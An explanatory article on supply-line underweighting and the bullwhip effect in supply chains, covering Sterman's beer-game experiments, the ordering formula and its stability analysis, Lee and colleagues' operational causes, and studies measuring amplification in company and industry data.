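# Supply-line underweighting and the bullwhip effect in human-managed delayed systems

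## Delays, pipelines and overcorrection

Supply-line underweighting is the error of giving too little weight to corrections already ordered that have yet to take effect. People controlling a slow-responding system see that it is still short of its target, order another correction, and have too much once everything arrives. Management researchers have studied the error mainly in supply chains, where it is one of several causes of the bullwhip effect, the tendency of orders to swing more widely at each step back from the shop to the factory.

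John Sterman, an MIT management scholar whose experiments are central to this subject, illustrates the error with a hotel shower in *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (2015). A guest turns on the shower and finds the water freezing. The guest turns up the hot tap, feels no change and turns it up again. When the temperature seems right, the guest steps in, then jumps out a second later because the water is scalding.

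The *stock* is the quantity the guest wants to control, here the water temperature at the showerhead. The *target* is the temperature the guest would like. The *delay* is the time hot water takes to travel from the tap to the showerhead. The *supply line*, or pipeline, consists of the corrections the guest has made that have not yet taken effect, here the hotter water still in the pipe. The scalding is an *overcorrection*, a correction that carries the system past its target. Each turn of the tap made sense given the water on the guest's skin at that moment, but the guest failed to account for the water still in the pipe.

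Sterman finds the same structure in more than a dozen settings, some of them a long way from plumbing:

| System | Stock | Supply line | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop or warehouse | Inventory | Goods on order | Business cycles |
| Commercial property | Existing buildings | Buildings under development | Booms and busts |
| Hog farming | Hogs | Immature and gestating hogs | The "hog cycle" |
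| Electric cooker | Temperature of the pot | Heat in the coils | Overcooked dinner |
| Social drinking | Alcohol in the blood | Alcohol in the stomach | Drunkenness |

When there is no delay, there is no supply line to overlook, and a very simple rule is enough. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, illustrates this with the example of hammering a nail, which comes from a 1960 book by the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram. The carpenter checks whether the nail sticks out of the board, hits it if it does, checks again, and stops when the head is flush. The rule works because each blow moves the nail immediately and the carpenter sees the result immediately.

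Suppose a diner in a restaurant follows the same rule, ordering dinner whenever they are hungry. The kitchen needs time to cook, so the diner is still hungry when the waiter next passes, and orders another dinner. The ordering stops only when the first meal arrives, and by then the kitchen is preparing several more that the diner doesn't need. The rule fails because it ignores meals that have been ordered but not yet served, even though its goal is right and it reads the stock correctly.

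Sterman says people overlook the supply line all the time when they use an electric cooker, whose coils keep heating the pan after the cook switches off the current. He doesn't claim that they do so in a restaurant, where hardly anyone forgets the food they have already ordered. Whether managers attend to their supply line is, for him, an open question to be settled case by case. Sometimes the lag is too short to matter. In other cases the information is missing or easy to overlook, as in a market where no firm knows what the others have planned.

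Inventory managers' standard measure is the *inventory position*, which is the stock on hand plus the supply line, less any backlog (accepted customer orders not yet filled). A shop with 5 cases on the shelf, 20 on order and 3 owing to customers has an inventory position of 22. Sterman credits Clark and Scarf, in a 1960 paper on inventories held at several levels, with showing that a manager should give goods on order as much weight as goods on hand. A large supply line can be necessary, since a retailer who wants 1,000 units a week from a supplier who takes six weeks to deliver must always have 6,000 on order. Trouble comes when the manager sees low stock and ignores those 6,000 units when placing the next order.

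### The bullwhip effect

Most of the research uses a simplified supply chain with four stages. A retailer sells to customers and orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler orders from a distributor, and the distributor orders from a factory, which makes the goods. Orders travel up the chain and goods travel down it. Both take time, so each stage must manage its own stock and its own supply line. Each stage sees demand only through the orders of its immediate customer. The distributor, for example, sees only what the wholesaler ordered, including any extra the wholesaler added out of worry about running short.

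In the bullwhip effect, orders in a supply chain become more variable with each stage further from the customer. Researchers measure this with the *amplification ratio*, which is the size or variance of the swings in a stage's orders divided by that of the orders it receives. A ratio above 1 means the stage's orders swing more than the orders it receives.

Strictly, that definition covers amplification alone, but two other signs usually come with it, and Sterman illustrates all three with United States production figures from 1950 to 2013:

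- **Oscillation.** Production overshoots and undershoots its long-run trend again and again. The main swing is the business cycle, which lasts about four and a half years on average.
- **Amplification.** The yearly growth rate of output, measured month by month, has a standard deviation of 11.7% for consumer goods and 17.6% for materials, which sit further from the customer. The swings in materials are thus about one and a half times as large.
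- **Phase lag.** Output of materials tends to reach its peaks and troughs later than output of consumer goods.

These national totals show the pattern but provide little evidence about its cause. Makers of materials also sell to builders and machinery firms, whose demand has its own fluctuations, so some of the extra swing may have nothing to do with how firms order stock.

### Where the ideas came from

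The basic observation predates research on supply chains. In the early 1900s the French economist Albert Aftalion compared business cycles to heating a room with a coal fire. Someone who goes by the thermometer will keep adding coal while the room is cold, and will find it unbearably hot once all the coal has caught. Aftalion thought people would soon learn from experience not to do this with a fire. He was less hopeful about entrepreneurs, who he thought looked at current profits and overlooked investment already under way.

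The modern work begins with Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer. In the Second World War he built servomechanisms, devices that use feedback to correct their own position, including one that kept a ship's radar antenna steady as the ship rolled. He joined MIT's new management school in 1956 and talked with managers from General Electric, whose appliance factory in Kentucky had large swings in production. Forrester recalled that the plant ran three shifts, seven days a week, in one year and laid off half its workers two or three years later (Martinez-Moyano, 2024, *History of the Beer Game*). The managers blamed the business cycle, which Forrester found "not entirely persuasive".

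Forrester wrote out a simulation by hand in a notebook, one line per week, calculating each week's production from the previous week's inventory and backlog. Production swung even when he held customer demand constant. In their biographical profile *Jay Wright Forrester*, Lane and Sterman (2011) compare this result with his wartime work on an antenna servo. The servo damped disturbances, while the chain of shops, distributors and factories magnified them, even though each manager's policy was sensible from that manager's position.

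Forrester published a model of a three-stage chain in *Harvard Business Review* in 1958 and the full account in his book *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961. In the 1958 model, a 10% rise in retail sales is enough to produce all three signs.

A classroom exercise developed alongside the theory. Martinez-Moyano traces a physical version for four players to 1961, the goal of minimizing total cost to 1969, the beer theme to 1973, and the name "Beer Distribution Game" to a 1984 paper by Sterman. Each player runs one stage of the supply chain and decides every week how much to order. In the 1980s, Sterman treated the game as an experiment. He kept the players' records, fitted an ordering rule to them, and found that most players gave their supply line far too little weight.

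The word "bullwhip" came from industry. Procter & Gamble noticed that orders for its Pampers diapers fluctuated even though babies use diapers at a steady rate, and called this pattern a "bullwhip". Some other industries called it a "whiplash" or "whipsaw". Reese (1995), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that Seungjin Whang liked to explain his research with Hau Lee by telling the diaper story. Two years later, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, brought the story to a wide audience of managers. It reported that retail sales varied modestly, distributors' orders varied surprisingly widely, and Procter & Gamble's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more. Hewlett-Packard found the same pattern with one of its printers. The reseller's orders varied much more than its sales, and the printer division's orders for integrated circuits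 varied more again.

### Two claims that often get merged

Swings in orders could grow as they move up a supply chain, away from the customer, even if people did not ignore their supply line, and the reverse is also possible. Discussions of the bullwhip effect tend to treat these two claims as one.

Amplification doesn't require a mistake. Sterman describes a factory that ships 10,000 units a week, wants 50,000 in inventory, and needs four weeks to turn a change of schedule into finished goods. Orders rise without warning to 11,000 a week and stay there. For four weeks the factory ships 11,000 a week but makes only 10,000, so inventory drops to 46,000. To get back to 50,000, the factory has to make more than it ships, for example 12,000 a week for four weeks, before settling at 11,000. In that case production rises by 2,000 at its peak in response to a 1,000 rise in orders, an amplification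 ratio of 2. Production also peaks later than orders. The manager could avoid the overshoot only by accepting a permanently smaller inventory.

Many people don't anticipate this amplification. When Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave the problem to 225 graduate students at MIT's management school as a paper exercise, only 44% drew production rising above orders.

Suppose the manager follows the carpenter's rule and schedules 12,000 units a week whenever inventory is below 50,000. The extra units take four weeks to appear, so inventory doesn't return to its target until the eighth week, when another four weeks of extra production is already on its way. Inventory then climbs to 54,000. If the manager cuts production to 10,000 a week, again ignoring the units already on their way, inventory sinks to 46,000 and the cycle begins again. Both this manager and the careful one reach the same peak production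 of 12,000 a week, so a supplier could not tell them apart from the first surge in orders, only from the swings that continue at this factory after the other has settled.

Sterman makes the same distinction with a fuller simulation. Orders rise by 20%, manufacturing takes eight weeks, and the managers count everything already in production. Production starts peak 42% above their old level, a little over twice the change in orders, and then settle smoothly. He concludes that amplification and lag are inevitable however clever the managers are, but that oscillation arises only when they at least partly ignore the delay. His conclusion concerns swings that a chain creates itself. A chain whose customers buy in cycles will also swing, even if its managers account for everything in production, so oscillation in company data is weaker evidence that managers ignore the delay than oscillation in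 an experiment where demand is flat.

Managers can also have good reasons to order erratically. A retailer that expects a supplier to run short and fill only a fraction of each competing retailer's order does well to ask for more than it wants. Bulk discounts and temporary price cuts also reward uneven buying. These are *operational causes*, features of a supply chain that lead even rational managers to amplify orders, and *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) sets out the standard list of them. *Behavioural causes*, such as supply-line underweighting, are errors of judgement that amplify orders when no operational cause is present. The distinction matters when trying to reduce amplification, because changing prices or incentives should work on managers who are responding rationally to them, but may do little for managers who have lost track of what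 they ordered.

People can also ignore a supply line without causing a bullwhip effect. The hotel guest has no supplier to pass the swings on to. A shopkeeper with steady customers might ignore the goods on order without harm, because there is no gap in stock to correct.

Sterman acknowledges that individual firms usually do track the materials they have on order and the plants they are building. They tend to miss the total that all their competitors have on the way, so an industry can build far too much even when each firm's own records are accurate. If that is right, the supply-line neglect that experimenters observe in individual players may occur in real markets mostly at the industry level, where no one person is responsible for the count.

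The two claims rest on different evidence. Company accounts and industry statistics can show whether orders amplify changes in demand, but they seldom show what a manager was thinking. The beer game and other laboratory tasks are better for studying how people decide, because the experimenter sets the demand and the delays and can see every order in the pipeline. Researchers have also had language models take the players' roles. The evidence is much thinner for developers who repeatedly retrain a reward model, which learns from human judgements and produces scores used to train another model. That evidence consists of an analogy with delayed systems like these and a few public reports of corrections that went too far.

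## Theory: why ignoring the pipeline causes oscillation

In his 1987 paper, Sterman condensed the way people place orders into one formula, and that formula is enough to show how a neglected supply line produces swings:

orders = max(0, expected demand + α × (S′ − stock − β × supply line))

"Stock" here means goods on hand less any backlog, so it can be negative. The manager starts from expected demand, because ordering that amount replaces what customers take and leaves the stock unchanged. The remaining terms correct for being away from target. The "max(0, …)" stops orders from going negative. Managers can sometimes cancel an order, but Sterman treats cancelling as a separate decision with its own costs.

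The adjustment rate, α, is the fraction of the perceived gap that the manager orders each period. A manager with α = 0.5 orders half of whatever still seems to be missing each time. The supply-line weight, β, is the fraction of the supply line that the manager takes into account. At β = 1 the manager counts every unit on order, and at β = 0 the manager ignores orders until they arrive. Sterman expected most people's β to fall between 0 and 1, since goods on order are less noticeable than goods on the shelf and don't appear directly in the costs.

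S′ equals the manager's desired stock plus β times the desired supply line, so a manager who ignores the supply line (β = 0) also ignores the target for it.

Sterman based this formula on anchoring and adjustment, a mental shortcut in which people start from a familiar number and adjust it. He argued that shortages and surpluses push orders up and down roughly as the formula describes, not that managers work through it.

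A small shop sells 20 units a week, and its manager wants 50 in stock. When the manager places an order, the previous three have not yet arrived, so 60 units are normally on order. A leak then ruins 12 units, leaving 38 in stock. With α = 0.5, a manager who counts the whole supply line has S′ = 110, calculates a gap of 110 − 38 − 60 = 12, and orders 20 + 0.5 × 12 = 26. A manager who ignores the supply line has S′ = 50, calculates the same gap as 50 − 38 = 12, and also orders 26.

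Their orders start to differ in the second week. The stock is still 38, since nothing extra has arrived, but there are now 66 units on order. The first manager sees a gap of 6 and orders 23. The second manager sees the same 12-unit gap as before and orders another 26.

### Why a unit on order should count like one on the shelf

An order placed today can't change the stock until it arrives, and by then everything already on order will have arrived too. The stock at that moment will be today's stock plus today's supply line plus today's order, minus what customers have bought in the meantime. The order should therefore depend only on the inventory position, which is the stock plus the supply line. A shop with 38 units in stock and 66 on order should place the same order as one with 50 in stock and 54 on order, which means β = 1 in the formula.

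This reasoning underlies the result that Sterman credits to Clark and Scarf. In a chain of several stages, each should also count the stock at the stages it supplies. The argument assumes that customers wait when the shop runs out and that deliveries take a known time. If customers go elsewhere, a unit that arrives too late can't be sold to them, so the simple sum is no longer enough to decide how much to order.

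To account for the supply line correctly, a manager must also know how large it should be. Suppose the manager of the shop wrongly believes that 40 units on order are enough, when steady deliveries require 60. With β = 1, the manager sets S′ at 90 and the stock settles at 30, which is 20 below target. With β = 0, the mistake has no effect and the stock can settle at 50. Giving the supply line somewhat less weight can therefore be reasonable when managers have poor information about delivery times, because it reduces the lasting shortage or surplus that a wrong supply-line target causes, although a low β produces swings.

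### Recovering from a shortage of 12 units

The table shows what happens in the shop under managers who all have an α of 0.5 and differ only in β. The β of 0.34 is the average Sterman estimated from players of the beer game. Orders are in units above the normal 20 a week.

| β | Extra units ordered in weeks 1 to 5 | Largest overshoot | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 | 15 | Stock falls to 18 below target, then rises to 21 above |
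| 0.34 | 6, 5.0, 4.1, 3.4, 0.9 | 7.4 | Stock falls to 4 below target, then rises to 2 above |
| 0.9 | 6, 3.3, 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.4 | Settles |
| 1 | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 | 0 | Settles |

The manager with β = 0 orders 27 extra units to replace 12, which accounts for the overshoot of 15. By the time the first extra delivery reaches the shelf, in week 5, the manager has placed four orders for 6 units each. The manager then responds to the surplus with the same mistake in reverse, cutting orders week after week. The reduced deliveries continue after the surplus has gone, and each swing is larger than the one before.

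The manager with β = 0.34 also overshoots, but the swings die out. Orders start falling in the second week because this manager subtracts part of the supply line from the gap.

The pattern follows from a short piece of algebra. Let o(t) be the order in period t minus demand, and let k be the number of earlier orders still on their way whenever the manager decides (3 in the shop). Demand stays constant and orders stay above zero. Between one decision and the next, the stock changes by o(t−k), the old order that has just come in. The supply line changes by o(t) − o(t−k), the new order less the one that has left the pipeline. The manager reacts to the first change with strength α and to the second with strength αβ, so:

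o(t+1) = o(t) − α × o(t−k) − αβ × [o(t) − o(t−k)]

Collecting terms gives:

o(t+1) = (1 − αβ) × o(t) − α(1 − β) × o(t−k)

The last term makes the swings possible. It subtracts a multiple of an order placed several periods ago, so a burst of large orders leads to a burst of small ones later. The term's strength depends on 1 − β, the fraction of the supply line that the manager ignores.

At β = 1 that term is zero and the equation reduces to o(t+1) = (1 − α) × o(t). The delay no longer appears in the equation, so the length of the pipeline doesn't affect stability. For any α up to 1, the extra orders shrink smoothly towards zero. If α is between 1 and 2, meaning the manager orders more than the whole gap, the extra orders alternate between positive and negative as they shrink. Sterman's conclusion that oscillation comes from partly ignoring the delay therefore holds only for managers who don't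 order more than they think is missing.

### How slowly a forgetful manager has to act

At β = 0 the equation becomes o(t+1) = o(t) − α × o(t−k). The manager's orders come down only when old orders arrive. To find out when this leads to swings, suppose the extra orders are multiplied by the same number z every period. Substituting that into the equation gives:

z^(k+1) − z^k + α = 0

Extra orders can die out smoothly, without changing sign, only if the equation has a solution z between 0 and 1. The equation can be written as z^k (1 − z) = α. Between 0 and 1, the left side reaches its maximum of k^k/(k+1)^(k+1) at z = k/(k+1). If α is above that maximum, there is no such solution, and orders must swing above and below demand. For k = 1 the limit is 1/4. *On oscillation of difference equations with continuous time and variable delays* (2019) uses this threshold to show that an equation of this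 kind with a coefficient of 0.27 oscillates.

The swings still die out if α is below 2cos(kπ/(2k+1)), and they grow if α is above it. At this limit they do neither, which happens when z is a complex number of size 1. The angle of z, θ, is how far the cycle advances each period. Matching sizes in the equation gives α = 2 sin(θ/2), and matching angles gives θ = π/(2k+1) for the slowest cycle, which is the first to become unstable as α rises. Combining the two gives the limit, where a full cycle lasts 4k + 2 periods.

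| Earlier orders still on their way (k) | No oscillation if α is at most | Swings die out if α is below | Cycle length at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 6 periods |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 10 periods |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 14 periods |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 26 periods |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 42 periods |

The shop manager, with β = 0, has an α of 0.5, just above the limit of 0.45 for k = 3, so the swings in the earlier table grow a little each time. To avoid overshooting altogether, the manager would have to order at most 1.3 extra units in the first week after losing 12.

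A manager who ignores the supply line can still avoid swings by being very patient, but longer delays require more patience. A manager who counts the supply line can order all 12 missing units at once and stop. Sterman found by simulation that α = 1 and β = 1 gave the lowest cost in the beer game. If there is no delay, as for the carpenter, k is 0 and β makes no difference.

### Why amplification remains when oscillation disappears

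Suppose that, instead of the leak, demand at the shop rises permanently from 20 to 24 units a week, and the manager recognizes the change immediately. The stock falls until the first larger order arrives, as it did at the factory whose orders rose to 11,000 a week. Here it falls by 16 units, and the manager has to order more than customers buy to rebuild it.

With β = 1 and α = 0.5, the manager orders 32 units, then 28, 26 and 25, and settles at 24. Orders peak 12 units above their old level after demand rises by 4, so the amplification ratio is 3. With β = 0, the manager orders 26, 28, 30 and 32, reaching the same peak three weeks later. The stock then climbs to 18 units above target, and the swings continue.

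The careful manager can lower the peak by choosing a smaller α, at the price of a longer shortage.

Sterman's simulated factory works the same way in more detail, and a 20% rise in orders pushes its production starts up by more than 42%. Before the rise, the factory sells 10,000 units a week and holds four weeks of sales in inventory and eight weeks of output in production. Afterwards, the managers want 48,000 units in inventory instead of 40,000, and 96,000 in production instead of 80,000. To build up both stocks, production starts have to exceed shipments by a total of 24,000 units. Suppliers of materials see a large surge in orders, most of which is temporary.

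Meanwhile, the factory's inventory immediately drops from 4 weeks of sales to 3.3 and keeps falling for more than six weeks, until finished output catches up with shipments. At the worst point, the factory can't fill about 5% of its orders and loses them.

The response to a rise in demand is late partly because of the physical delay and partly because managers are cautious. In the shop, a manager with β = 1 who recognizes the new demand at once places the largest order in the first week, and only the deliveries are late. The factory's managers average past orders over about eight weeks, because changing the production schedule after every random jump would be expensive. They therefore take time to recognize a real rise, so production starts peak about four weeks after demand rises, and finished output peaks about a quarter of a year after the rise. Advance notice from customers could shorten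 the part of the lag caused by caution.

These managers don't quite have a β of 1 either, although they track every unit in production. They aim to close a gap in inventory over eight weeks and a gap in work in production over two. Alone, these times would give the supply line far more weight than the stock, but the managers also raise their target for work in production whenever inventory is short, since they want to produce more. Together, these reactions add 0.625 units to weekly starts for each missing unit of inventory and subtract 0.5 for each unit already in production. In the ordering rule, α is therefore about 0.63 and β is 0.8, and the factory still settles smoothly.

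### What control theory adds

Engineers have analysed nearly the same rule using control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves through feedback. The textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) traces this work to Herbert Simon, who applied control theory to a production problem in 1952. A 1982 design based production on inventory and incoming orders, without feedback from work in progress, so its β was in effect 0. Another group added that feedback in 1994.

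The recurrence for the shop has two terms, one immediate and one delayed. *Pantograph Difference Equations* (2026) shows that disturbances in an equation of this form die out if the absolute values of its two coefficients add up to less than 1. *Global Dynamical Behaviours and Periodicity of a Certain Quadratic-Rational Difference Equation* (2021) gives a version for any number of terms as Clark's theorem (a different Clark from the one who worked with Scarf). For a manager who never orders more than the whole gap, the absolute values add up to 1 + α(1 − 2β), so disturbances die out whenever β is above one half.

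A manager who counts more than half of the supply line will see any swings die out, however long the delay. With short delays, a smaller fraction is enough. In the shop, where k is 3, swings fade at α = 0.5 if β is above about 0.08, and at α = 1 if β is above about 0.38. A manager with β = 0.34 therefore still overshoots by 7 units at the slower speed, but the swings fade, while at the higher speed they grow.

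In *An analysis of the effect of response speed on the Bullwhip effect*, Udenio, Fransoo and colleagues (2013) studied a firm that closes only a fraction of its inventory gap and a fraction of its pipeline gap each period. They found that reacting more strongly to inventory than to the pipeline (β below 1) can improve performance over β = 1, but makes it sensitive to the exact settings. Reacting more strongly to the pipeline is robust but doesn't achieve the best performance.

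In the shop, when α = 0.5, the manager with β = 0.9 gets the stock back to target sooner than the manager with β = 1. The total distance from target, summed over the weeks after the first extra delivery arrives, is about 10.8 with β = 0.9 and 12 with β = 1. Underweighting the supply line slightly makes up for the slow adjustment rate. At α = 1 the advantage disappears, because the manager with β = 1 corrects the whole shortage with one order and the manager with β = 0.9 overshoots.

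A β slightly below 1 is therefore weak evidence of bad management by itself. The damage depends on how far β is below 1, how aggressively the manager orders and how long deliveries take. With a delay like the shop's, a β of 0.34 is far too low for the loss to be trivial.

The way a manager sets the supply-line target also matters. *On the dynamics of order pipeline inventory in a nonlinear order-up-to system* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares two methods. Under "reactive" control, the target depends only on forecast demand and delivery time. Under "proactive" control, the manager also raises it when stock is short, as in Sterman's factory. Proactive control always produced a larger bullwhip effect and could produce more oscillation, but it brought the stock back faster. The difference may arise because, in the algebra of Sterman's factory, raising the supply-line target during a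 shortage amounts to reacting more strongly to the stock, which lowers β even for a manager who keeps track of every order.

Lin and colleagues also studied the effect of ruling out negative orders, which means the firm can't return surplus goods to its supplier. Most earlier analyses leave out this limit to keep the mathematics simple. The limit always reduced both the bullwhip effect and the oscillation, but it slowed recovery. In the shop, it stops the swings of the manager with β = 0 from growing. However large a surplus becomes, it can't shrink faster than the 20 units a week that customers buy. While it shrinks, the manager orders nothing and the pipeline empties, so the next shortage starts from much the same point each time.

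The simple equations are thus better at predicting whether swings begin than how large they become. *Stability Analysis and Stabilization Strategies for Linear Supply Chains*, which models long chains of suppliers, similarly warns that effects the simple equations leave out dominate once swings are large, and one of its simulations disagreed with the predictions. It also found that managers could stabilize the whole chain by looking ahead, even by considerably less time than they needed to adjust. That fits the result for β, since counting what is on order is a way of looking ahead.

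All this assumes that the supplier can always deliver. When a supplier runs out, the delay gets longer and customers may stop trusting its promises. The conference paper *Behavioral Drivers of Supply Chain Instability* simulates a supplier and a customer whose trust depends on past deliveries and affects how long the customer expects to wait. Supply-line underweighting was the main source of large swings in its simulations, and trust mostly changed the size of those swings. The modellers claim this ranking only for the range of settings they tried, and the simulations don't measure how much real customers' trust varies.

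*Behavioral causes of the bullwhip effect* (2017), a later version of the work by Udenio and colleagues, found that performance depends on how the manager's biases combine with the pattern of demand, and advised against recommending one policy for every kind of demand. Suppose the shop's manager keeps the forecast at 20, ignores the supply line and has α = 0.4, just low enough for swings to die out when demand is steady. If demand rises and falls in a 14-week cycle, the manager's orders swing almost nine times as widely as demand. If demand alternates from one week to the next, orders swing a sixth as widely as demand. With the same α but β = 1, the manager's orders vary less than demand in both cases.

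*Characterization of the Bullwhip Effect in Linear, Time-Invariant Supply Chains* derives conditions that predict the bullwhip effect and limit its size from the ordering policy alone, whatever the customer demand. This is compatible with the 2017 result, because a limit that holds for every pattern of demand must allow for the worst one. The amplification a company records therefore depends on how quickly customer demand fluctuates as well as on how its managers order. A manager who ignores the supply line can appear to order carefully for years if demand happens to fluctuate at a speed that causes little amplification.

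## Company and industry data: how common amplification is and what causes it

By the 1980s, studies of national statistics had found that production varied more than sales. Economists had reasonably expected the opposite, because a manufacturer with a warehouse can run its factory at a steady rate, letting stock build up when sales are slow and drawing it down when they are brisk. In 1997, Lee and colleagues offered four explanations, none of which requires managers to make mistakes.

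### Four reasons for a careful manager to amplify

Lee and colleagues started with an ideal shop that meets four conditions: it has no need to forecast from past sales, its supplier can always deliver after a fixed delay, placing an order costs nothing beyond the goods, and the price never changes. The best policy is then to bring the inventory position back to the same target every week. If the shop sold 23 units last week, it orders 23, so its orders vary exactly as much as its sales. Lee and colleagues then dropped the conditions one at a time, and each time the best policy made orders vary more than sales.

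The first condition fails when one week's sales help predict the next week's. A retailer who has a good week then orders enough to replace what she sold, plus extra because she expects more good weeks. If the correlation between one week's sales and the next is 0.5, then under their formula the variance of her orders is 1.75 times that of her sales even if goods arrive at once, and 2.8 times if delivery takes three weeks. She counts everything on order, so her β is 1. Her supplier sees only her orders, forecasts from them, and amplifies the variation again.

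Firms batch their orders weekly or monthly because each order costs money to process and a full truck is cheaper per unit than a half-empty one. Procter & Gamble estimated that each invoice cost it between $35 and $75 to process, according to the article in MIT Sloan Management Review. The effect on the supplier depends on when the orders fall. Suppose five shops each sell about 20 units a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and order once every five days. Their customers together buy about 100 units a day, with a standard deviation of 9.

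| When the five shops order | Standard deviation of the supplier's daily orders |
|---|---|
| Each on a different day | 9 |
| Each on a day picked at random | 90 |
| All on the same day | 200 |

Orders tend to bunch. Many factories run their planning software once a month, and salespeople hurry to close deals before their quotas fall due. Lee and colleagues mention manufacturers that receive more than 70% of a month's orders in the last week.

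When prices go up and down, buyers can save money by buying ahead. In one example, a retailer fills her stock to 100 units when the manufacturer's price is low. When the price goes back up, she orders nothing until her stock drops below 30, then tops it up to 30 each period until the next price cut. Her customers buy at their usual rate throughout. The article in MIT Sloan Management Review cites an estimate that 80% of transactions between grocery manufacturers and distributors involved buying ahead in this way, usually because of an attractive offer. The drug and consumer goods company Bristol-Myers Squibb reported sales growth of 5% in a quarter when investors expected 13%, reportedly because its own trade deals had filled distributors' warehouses in an earlier quarter. Its share price fell from $74 to $67, and a group of shareholders sued.

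Customers inflate their orders when they expect a shortage. Suppose a manufacturer can make only half of what its customers have ordered and sends each of them half of their order. A retailer who wants 100 units can get them by ordering 200. In the model by Lee and colleagues, identical retailers place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce, and each orders more than it would if supply were unlimited. Retailers have this incentive only when demand is high, so their orders then rise more than their sales. General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard removed much of the incentive by allocating scarce products according to past sales, so that a larger order does not get a customer a larger share.

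Lee and colleagues suggested that this kind of reasoning might also explain the beer game. Players don't know the pattern of customer demand, so they can reasonably treat a jump in orders as a sign of future demand, and the delay in deliveries magnifies their response. Lee and colleagues also agreed, from their own experience of the game, that players lose track of what they have ordered. Sterman points out that the game has no bulk discounts, price changes or rivals competing for scarce stock, which rules out three of the four causes. The fourth, forecast updating, remains possible in the standard game, and later experimenters had to remove it separately.

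Lee and colleagues thought companies would do better to change the system around managers, for example by giving manufacturers access to shops' sales figures, than to train the managers.

### How much forecasting alone can add

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, put a number on the first cause. Their retailer forecasts by averaging sales over the last p periods, waits L periods for deliveries, and orders whatever brings the inventory position up to a target based on the forecast. When sales in different periods are independent of each other:

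variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a four-week delivery time and an eight-week average, the ratio is at least 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

Suppose the shop sells one unit more than usual in a single week. The eight-week average rises by an eighth of a unit. The target has to cover four weeks of sales, so it rises by half a unit, and the manager orders 1.5 extra units instead of 1. Eight weeks later the good week drops out of the average, the target falls back, and the manager orders half a unit less than usual. The variance of the shop's orders is therefore 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 times the variance of customer demand. If the wholesaler applies the same rule to the shop's orders, the variance of its own orders is 7.4 times that of customer demand.

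The formula gives a lower bound because orders vary a little more when managers recalculate their safety stock from recent forecasting errors. Without that adjustment the formula gives the exact ratio, as Michna (2014) showed in *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*. The model also assumes that the retailer can return surplus goods for free, but this made little difference in simulations that Chen, Drezner and colleagues report in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter on the same model. They also show that amplification is smaller when weeks of high demand tend to follow one another, and when the forecast averages demand over more periods. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of eight reduces the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.5.

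This retailer counts every unit on order and closes the whole gap each week, so α and β are both 1. The ratio of 2.5 comes entirely from adjusting the target to recent sales. Doing so isn't fully rational either, at least when sales are independent from week to week, because the best forecast would then be the long-run average and the target should never move. But a manager who doesn't know whether demand has shifted has to guess, and a moving average is a common way to do it.

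### How many firms amplify

Case studies have found the bullwhip effect in the supply chains for pasta, soup, frozen dinners, toys and groceries. In *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray and Mendelson (2012) warn against generalizing from these studies, because researchers tend to write up the companies where the effect appears. Results from broader samples are more mixed.

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) used industry-level data from the United States and counted an industry as amplifying if the variance of the goods flowing into it was greater than the variance of its sales. Wholesalers amplified, but retail industries generally didn't, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Demand was not much more volatile for manufacturers than for retailers, although it would be if swings grew steadily up the chain. Industries with highly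 seasonal sales tended to smooth the swings, probably because a firm that knows December will be busy can start building stock months earlier.

Cachon and colleagues acknowledged that individual firms might amplify even where their industry does not. Bray and Mendelson followed up with the quarterly accounts of 4,689 public companies and found that about two-thirds amplified. The average amplification was fairly small, at 15.8% of the variability of demand, and the median was 6.7%. Only 24% of companies were between half and twice the average, so one company's figure is a poor guide to the typical company.

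If four firms in a row each raised the variance of orders by 15.8%, the total increase would be about 80%. Bray and Mendelson couldn't check this on actual chains because their data don't show who sells to whom. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* links suppliers to buyers using an accounting rule that requires American companies to disclose their major customers. Across 14,933 observations of linked buyers and suppliers, the average amplification ratio was 1.90.

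| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cachon and colleagues | 75 US industries, monthly | Goods flowing in against sales | 39 industries amplify, or 61 with seasonal swings removed |
| Bray and Mendelson | 4,689 US public companies, quarterly, 1974–2008 | A company's purchases against its own sales | 65% amplify; mean excess 15.8% |
| *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* | 14,933 US buyer–supplier observations, quarterly, 1976–2009 | Variability at the supplier against variability at its customer | Average ratio of 1.90 |

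The ratio of 1.90 is much larger than the ratio of about 1.16 that Bray and Mendelson's mean implies, but the two figures measure different things. A supplier's variability also reflects the behavior of its other customers, so some of the difference in variability between a supplier and one major customer may be unrelated to how either manages its stock.

More recent work hasn't settled on a better estimate. *Unraveling Behavioral Ordering*, published about a decade after Bray and Mendelson's study, still cites two-thirds as the share of firms affected. It also cites earlier estimates of a 10% to 30% effect on profitability.

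A third of companies do not amplify, and that may also be sensible. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm weighs the cost of having the wrong amount of stock against the cost of changing its production rate. If holding stock or running out of it is expensive, the firm does best to follow demand closely, and it may amplify. If overtime and idle machines cost more, it does best to smooth production. A product with a longer shelf life is cheaper to store, so its maker can keep more of it and respond less sharply to a jump in sales.

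Bray and Mendelson also broke down the amplification by how early companies learned of changes in demand. With seasonal swings removed, 51% came from changes the companies learned of less than a quarter ahead, and 30% from changes they had known about for more than three quarters. Panic ordering when stock runs out, as seen in the beer game, is a poor explanation for that 30%.

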